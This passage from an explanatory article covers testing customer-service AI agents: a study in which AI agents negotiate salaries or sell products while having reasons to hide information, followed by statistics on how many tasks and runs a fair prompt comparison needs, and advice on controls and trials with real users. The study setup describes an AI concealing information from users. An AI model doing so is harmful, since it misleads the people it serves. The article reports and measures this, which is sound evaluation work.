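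Simulations and tests with people pointed to different causes in conversations where the AI's and the user's goals partly conflicted. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios in 2,000 simulations and with 290 people. In some, an AI hiring manager negotiated a salary and start date. In others, the AI had a reason to hide information, for example to sell a product. The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise and other traits, and whether it showed the user some of its reasoning.

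In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest effects, but with real people the AI's traits mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. When the AI showed its reasoning in the sales scenario, a judging model rated it as less truthful in simulations but more truthful in conversations with people, while the people themselves found it less truthful. A company that wants to show customers its agent's chain of thought would therefore need to ask real customers how truthful they find it. The evidence on personality is weaker, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness and the analysis didn't include significance tests.

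### How many tasks does a fair test need?

Suppose an airline wants to know whether a new prompt makes its agent more reliable. The agent succeeds about half the time, and the developer tests it once on each of 50 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true value by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

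or about seven points, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of tasks. If the developer tests the new prompt on 50 different tasks, that result has the same error, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or ten points. Chance can easily shift a result by up to two standard errors, so even a 15-point gain could be luck.

Testing both prompts on the same tasks helps, because a task that is easy with one prompt is usually easy with the other. Only the tasks with different results then count. If the new prompt gains $b$ tasks and loses $c$, the standard error of the difference is

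$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With eight tasks gained and two lost out of 50, the gain is 12 points and the standard error is about six points instead of ten. This is still not conclusive, because if each of the ten tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

Repeated runs reduce the element of luck within each task, but they can't show how the prompt would do on other tasks. With $k$ runs of each task per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

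$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(v + \frac{2w}{k}\right)}$$

Here $w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task, and $v$ is the variance of the prompt's true effect across tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. The table assumes that $w$ is 0.125, half of the total variance at a 50% success rate, and that $v$ is 0.04, equivalent to a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Conversations per prompt | Standard error of the difference |
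|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 3.4 points |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 1.9 points |

Running 250 tasks five times each gives a more precise estimate than running 50 tasks 100 times each, with a quarter of the conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points with five runs per task, the developer would need about 280 tasks, more than the 165 in τ-bench. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, since pass^5 needs at least five per task.

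In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) report pass rates of 50% and 100% for different simulated personalities on the same task. But they ran only 19 simulations across five tasks and four personalities, so a single conversation could account for the difference.

### What else the test should include

The developer should set the test tasks aside before writing the prompt and keep close copies of them out of the prompt's examples, since agents do much better on tasks that resemble an example. Choosing the main measure in advance also helps. Otherwise, the developer could try average success, pass^5 and several pass marks, and report whichever favours the new prompt.

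The comparison also needs a control that uses about the same amount of computation. If the new prompt makes the agent reason before every action, the old prompt could run with more built-in reasoning so that both use a similar number of tokens. Another version could include the new prompt's checklists without the instruction to reason. Anthropic's test of the think tool had no such version. For a tone prompt, the control could be neutral text of the same length.

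The developer should test several wordings of both prompts and of the customers' requests, and repeat the comparison on the current model and on at least one that might replace it. At least two models should play the customers. Some customers should be polite, some terse and some forgetful, and the developer should vary anger and missing information separately.

Finally, real people should try both versions without knowing which is which. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends giving them a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area and checking whether the main conclusions still hold. With 100 conversations per prompt and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about seven points if the conversations are independent. A trial of that size can't confirm a five-point gain, but it can reveal a prompt that works in simulation and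 fails badly with people. Conversations with the same person tend to resemble each other, so 100 people with one conversation each would give the developer more information than 20 people with five each.
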